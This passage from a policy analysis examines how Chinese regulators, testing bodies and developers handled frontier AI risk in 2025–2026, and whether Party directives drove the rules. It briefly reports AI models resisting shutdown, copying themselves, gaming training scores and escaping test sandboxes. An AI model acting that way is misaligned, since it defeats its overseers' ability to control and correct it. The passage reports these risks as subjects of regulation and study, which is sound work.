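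Each model receives a "risk index" in each area. In the platform's figures for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index any model had reached rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

These figures track a running maximum, which can rise but never fall. If the riskiest model so far scores 40 and a new one scores 60, the maximum rises by 50%, even if every other new model scores 10. A jump therefore shows only that at least one developer has released a model riskier than all earlier ones. In the same period, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed at a stable low risk in every area. Cyberattack risk spiked early and then declined for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, so developers can evidently lower their models' risk index.

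In May 2026, AI Safety in China introduced the platform's first-quarter report with the finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference. Its 12 August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This rise is far larger than any in the 2025 figures, but version 2.0 may measure risk differently, so the two sets of figures can't be treated as one trend without checking the method.

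Besides being monitored, DeepSeek commissioned a study from Concordia AI, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which was published on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and had no veto over them, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms address the most obvious ways a paying client could influence its examiner. A subtler pressure remains, because Concordia AI also offers consulting and may want more clients.

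The "0813" in the model's name appears to be a date. If so, Concordia AI's November report came out more than three months after that version was finished. This was too late to delay it, though the report could still warn users and shape the next model.

### What developers did in 2026

Z.ai provided the clearest case of a Chinese developer delaying a model's release because of its capabilities. On 14 August 2026, the company said it would delay the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company evaluated the model with vetted security partners and published its scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench.

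*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Two weeks can be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws that a model finds. But Z.ai announced the length of this period without naming a test result that would have made it cancel the release. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer decide who used them.

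Z.ai was less careful with a sibling model, GLM-5.3 Flash. It first appeared under the name Ox Alpha and became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, before Z.ai confirmed the model was its own. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Flash may well be less capable at hacking, but for a time outsiders were using it without knowing whose safety policies applied.

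Other developers also paid more attention to safety that autumn. In October, AI Safety in China reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming the scores they are trained on, and Moonshot's curbs on offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. Such curbs can work well when Moonshot hosts the models, because it can watch requests and block accounts, but they are less effective for models with open weights.

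Open weights make outside testing easier. In her newspaper article about the Association's launch, Fu Ying argued that open-source models may be more exposed to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. Her argument is partly supported by the case of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model that foreign governments were able to assess. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites a joint evaluation by the United States and Britain that placed the model roughly level with American frontier models of six months earlier.

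### Who could stop a release

The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market by refusing its filing. If it feared a model's abilities, it could probably find grounds to refuse, though its published tests provide none. The filing requirement also covers public services rather than models as such. CAICT can withhold a certificate, and the company may lose some customers as a result. Concordia AI can publish bad results, but neither organization can forbid a release. The Association had not taken on testing when Singer and colleagues examined it.

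The government could almost certainly stop a release informally. It halted Ant Group's share offering in 2020, and no AI company would lightly defy a direct request from Beijing. But officials would be deciding case by case, with no set capability that triggers oversight. Developers would not know in advance which results would lead officials to intervene, and officials would have to learn of the danger in time, probably from the developer. Zhou Hui proposed giving the State Council an explicit power to suspend high-risk AI, which implies that he did not consider the existing powers sufficient.

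Trade policy came closest to a formal veto. In the summer of 2026, officials met AI companies to discuss restrictions or licences for exports of advanced models, possibly including open ones, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

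The October draft would regulate most models relatively lightly, with automatic licences for new open-source releases. Its proposed ban on exporting attack technology would let the commerce ministry block a transfer because of what a system can do. But exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the ban would work only if developers tested their own models for abilities such as escaping a sandbox and reported results that could lose them foreign sales.

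## What the documents share, and whether the directives drove the rules

The export rules of October 2026 contain China's clearest thresholds for frontier models, though none of the Party's directives on AI risk had called for thresholds. Most other measures look more like responses to the directives, because regulators issued them soon afterwards. But regulators may have started work on them before the directives, or reacted to the same events as the leaders.

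### The documents compared

| Document | Issuer and force | AI risks named | Capability trigger | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi; diplomatic principles | AI outside human control | None | None | TC260 based its first two Frameworks on it |
| Third Plenum Decision, July 2024 | Central Committee; binds officials | None | None | 2029 | Its term for supervision is now in the Cybersecurity Law |
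| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260; guidance | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and many others | None | None | Draft plan of standards, January 2025 |
| Politburo remarks, April 2025 | Xi; signal to officials | None | None | None | His formula is in the Plan and Framework 3.0 |
| White paper, May 2025 | State Council Information Office; explains policy | None specific | None | None | No clear one |
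| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260; guidance | As in 1.0, with more on open models and jobs | None | None | Call to draft a grading standard |
| Recommendations, October 2025 | Central Committee; basis for the Plan | None | None | 2030 | The Plan repeats their four policy instruments |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, October 2025 | NPC Standing Committee; commits the state | None | None | None | Possible legal basis for later rules |
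| Plan, March 2026 | NPC; steers officials | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | None | 2030 | Mid-term review still to come |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | TC260; guidance | Adds agents and models that resist shutdown | Grades "intelligence" without a threshold | None | The Foreign Ministry cited it the next day |
| Export rules, October 2026 | Commerce and science ministries; registration in force, licences in draft | Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Yes | Comments by 15 November 2026 | Exporters must register |

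Nearly all these texts pair safety with development. The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) gives priority to innovation and, in the next line, makes preventing risks its "starting point and ultimate goal". Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". On that view, a regulator who holds back a model for testing may reduce the danger from the model but increase the danger from slower development.

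The leaders also tend to call for general mechanisms, such as systems, norms, monitoring and assessment, rather than name specific dangers, and they leave others to decide what to look for. The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 did name sources of risk, but these were opaque models, invented facts and discrimination, which are faults of ordinary AI systems.

The technical bodies were more explicit from the start. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also told developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training, a measure that Sheehan and Singer later highlighted when discussing version 2.0. By then the committee had added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to its loss-of-control scenario, according to a Reuters report in The Standard,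 a Hong Kong newspaper.

This difference also appears within the technicians' own work. TC260 left the same risks out of the national standards that companies follow when they file a service with the CAC. Frontier risks appear most often in texts that are voluntary, that address foreign governments, or that concern foreign models and transfers abroad. The agent policy of May 2026 is a partial exception because it lists "operational loss of control". According to Reuters, it requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour.

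### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, nine months before the Third Plenum. Its best-known line is a call to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

That line predates Xi's use of it. Sheehan finds it in the ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee. The norms had little authority, but once Xi had adopted the principle, any official could cite it safely.

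A few weeks later, China signed the declaration on frontier AI risks at the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. Sheehan was cautious about what this proved, since the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and Beijing had long worried that other countries would shut it out of global rule-making.

The Initiative had a more visible effect at home. TC260 wrote versions 1.0 and 2.0 of its Framework to implement it. The official notice on version 3.0, which Xinhua carried, links the Initiative to those two versions but attributes the third to new trends in AI and new challenges in governing it. The notice also adopts a guiding principle of strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable, which closely resembles one of the four main points in Xi's Shanghai speech two months earlier.

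TC260 had a great deal of freedom in "implementing" the Initiative. It wrote about hospital software, weapons and self-copying models, but a principle of human control does not specify which of these topics to cover.

### Three tests of influence

The preparation test is whether officials were already working on a measure before the directive. If they were, the directive did not start the work, though it may have protected it or raised its priority. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that regulators adopted the labelling measures in mid-March 2025, about six weeks before Xi's remarks to the Politburo. The remarks therefore did not prompt the measures, even though the measures took effect four months after them, in September.

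The wording test is whether a measure cites or copies the directive. An unusual phrase is better evidence than a common one. According to ETV Bharat, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI when he answered American researchers' warnings in September 2026. Officials have used that phrase since 2018, so it doesn't show which directive he had in mind, if any.

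Matching words can also mislead. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a passage in the draft Plan about improving "perception and early warning". The passage shares two words with Xi's formula, but it is about officials using AI to detect threats, not about warning people of threats from AI. Even copied wording proves only that the drafters had read the directive, because officials have to fit their texts to the Party's line and might add its language to a measure they would have written anyway.

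The pace test is whether work sped up after the directive. Applying it requires a record of the earlier pace, and it can't separate the directive's effect from that of anything else that happened at the same time.

### Framework 1.0: an unlikely product of the Third Plenum

TC260 published version 1.0 of the Framework fifty days after Xinhua released the Third Plenum Decision. It almost certainly began work before the plenum, because Geopolitechs describes the drafting as a consensus-driven process that drew on the whole AI community, and TC260 also needed time to prepare an English translation. It had already listed weapons, deception and self-copying models in a technical document that February. The early start is inferred from these dates, and the CAC's leaders may have known what the Decision would contain before it came out.

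TC260's Framework opens by naming the Initiative as the text it implements, and does not mention the Decision there. This omission is weaker evidence against the Decision's influence than it seems, because the Framework is meant to build consensus with foreign governments and international organisations, and a Party reform plan that also covers pensions and rural land would have been an odd authority to cite to them. The Framework and the Decision's AI clause may both derive from the Initiative, since the China Media Project traced the clause to it as well.

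The pace of TC260's work is little help in judging whether the directives drove the rules. The committee produced at least two documents on generative AI safety in the six months before the Decision. In roughly the six months after it, the committee produced the Framework, a draft emergency guide and a draft plan of standards. That is a small increase in very small numbers, and the plan of standards was a follow-up to the Framework.

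### The Five-Year Plan: a copied formula

The Plan gives much stronger evidence of influence from above. Its drafters repeated Xi's three-part formula almost word for word, as AI Safety in China also noted. The formula is easy to trace from his speech, through the State Council's AI Plus opinions, to the Plan.

The mechanisms are older than the speech, as the national emergency plan and TC260's draft emergency guide show. Xi, or whoever drafted his remarks, may have taken the formula from officials who were already building these mechanisms.

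Those officials also did not clearly work faster afterwards. TC260 took about nine months to finalize the draft guide, compared with about eleven for its three national standards on generative AI. A practice guide ranks lower than a national standard, so some difference is unsurprising even without Xi's intervention. The directive shaped what the Plan's drafters wrote, but its effect on the emergency work is much less clear.

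### The AI law: repeated calls and an unfinished text

The State Council was already planning an AI Law in 2023, before the Third Plenum. In April 2025 Xi asked for faster work on laws and regulations, but the State Council dropped the draft law from the legislative plan it published the following month, as AI Safety in China reported. The plan uses the phrase "healthy development", but the phrase is too common to link the plan to Xi's April speech, since he had already called for AI's healthy development in 2018.

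If the directive had controlled the pace, the law should have advanced. Defenders of a top-down explanation can reply that officials may have settled the legislative plan before the Politburo met. They can also point out that Xi asked for laws and regulations in general, not one comprehensive statute, and that the legislature did add an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law that October. The State Council also returned to the subject in 2026, promising to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation.

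The best defense of the top-down explanation is that the leaders had also asked for growth. Singer and Sheehan date the original delay to a period when Beijing was loosening controls to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Officials who postponed the law could therefore claim to be following instructions. But this defense also weakens the explanation, because a directive with two aims can explain both a law and the absence of one.

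### Rival accounts of how policy is made

The most familiar account is that leaders set the direction and agencies carry it out. Paul Triolo comes close to this view in the DigiChina forum, where he describes study sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to the bureaucracy. The China Media Project reads policy this way when it looks to Framework 1.0 for the details of the Decision. A commentary in OhmyNews extends the account down to companies. It describes the CAC guiding TC260, whose Framework leads to national standards, then to industry rules, and finally to companies' own risk grading.

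Sheehan argues instead that experts and agencies push ideas upward and leaders endorse some of them. He calls this a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world conditions; the ideology of Xi and the Party; the "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists and companies argue; and the bureaucracy that drafts the rules. He warns that proposals often "pinball" between the layers instead of passing neatly through them.

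The 2023 rules on generative AI fit this account well. After the CAC published a strict draft, scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan find many of the scholars' suggestions in the final text.

By September 2025, Geopolitechs was more sceptical of the experts' influence, judging that many academic debates had little effect on policy. The proposed AI law supports that view, since scholars wrote several complete drafts and no bill followed. Yet the CAC asks the experts at TC260 to write the text, so they may have more influence than those who publish essays.

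A third account gives the main role to outside events, which move leaders and agencies alike. Singer and Sheehan develop it most fully. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak, and they find four periods since 2017:

- From 2017 to early 2020, China thought it was behind, invested heavily and regulated little.
- From 2020 to late 2022, it felt confident and cracked down on technology companies. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the leadership thought it could afford the damage.
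- From late 2022, ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, just as growth dropped to 3.1%. Regulators softened the generative AI rules, and the NDRC became their second signatory after the CAC.
- From early 2025, DeepSeek restored confidence while the economy stayed weak.

The theory is least useful in the last period, which covers most of the directives. Technological confidence should bring more control, and a weak economy should bring less. Confidence and economic strength had moved together until then, but in this period they diverged. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that this makes Beijing harder to predict. It also means that either stricter or looser rules after 2025 would fit their theory.

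Events in 2026 also support this account. Chinese agencies warned about the OpenClaw agent in February and March, and three of them, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the agent policy in May. Premier Li Qiang had just called for faster use of agents, and neither his report nor the Plan had asked for particular controls on them. OpenClaw's popularity explains the timing better than a directive does, although officials may have begun drafting before it appeared. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, was likewise responding to American models that excel at hacking, two of which he named in his September article.

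### Which evidence separates the accounts

Much of the record fits all three explanations. TC260 wrote more about frontier risks in each version of its Framework. Over the same two years, Xi spoke more strongly about risk, Chinese scientists kept up their warnings, and models began to escape from test environments, so any of these could explain the change. The launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association is just as hard to attribute. It had government support, prominent scientists promoted it, and it appeared weeks after DeepSeek's breakthrough at a summit that gave China a reason to have such a body.

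The history of the human control principle is more useful. The expert committee wrote it down fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT did not prompt the idea. But Xi took it up only after ChatGPT's release, when the subject had become urgent everywhere. In this case, experts supplied the idea, ChatGPT probably explains why the leadership took it up when it did, and Xi's endorsement made it a principle that TC260 could build on.

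ChatGPT's release seems to have prompted the generative AI rules. The CAC published its draft less than five months after the release and more than a year before the Third Plenum called for AI supervision. Xi, by contrast, probably shaped the formula in the Plan. Experts had proposed similar mechanisms, but officials adopted his particular sequence only after he had used it.

Neither the leaders' calls for an AI law nor the scholars' drafts were enough to produce one, which counts against any simple version of the first two accounts. Concern about growth explains the delay better, but it does not explain why the State Council chose to "accelerate" in 2026. The council might have been responding to more dangerous models, greater confidence in Chinese technology or Xi's earlier request.

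Future standards could provide better evidence, because TC260 often publishes its calls for drafters and its drafts, which show roughly when work began. The mandatory standard on agent safety is the most important one to follow. No Party directive so far makes a model's release depend on a test of dangerous capabilities. If TC260 put such a test into the standard before the leadership asked for one, that would count against the top-down account. If drafts left the test out until a Party text called for it, that would be the clearest evidence for the account on frontier AI.
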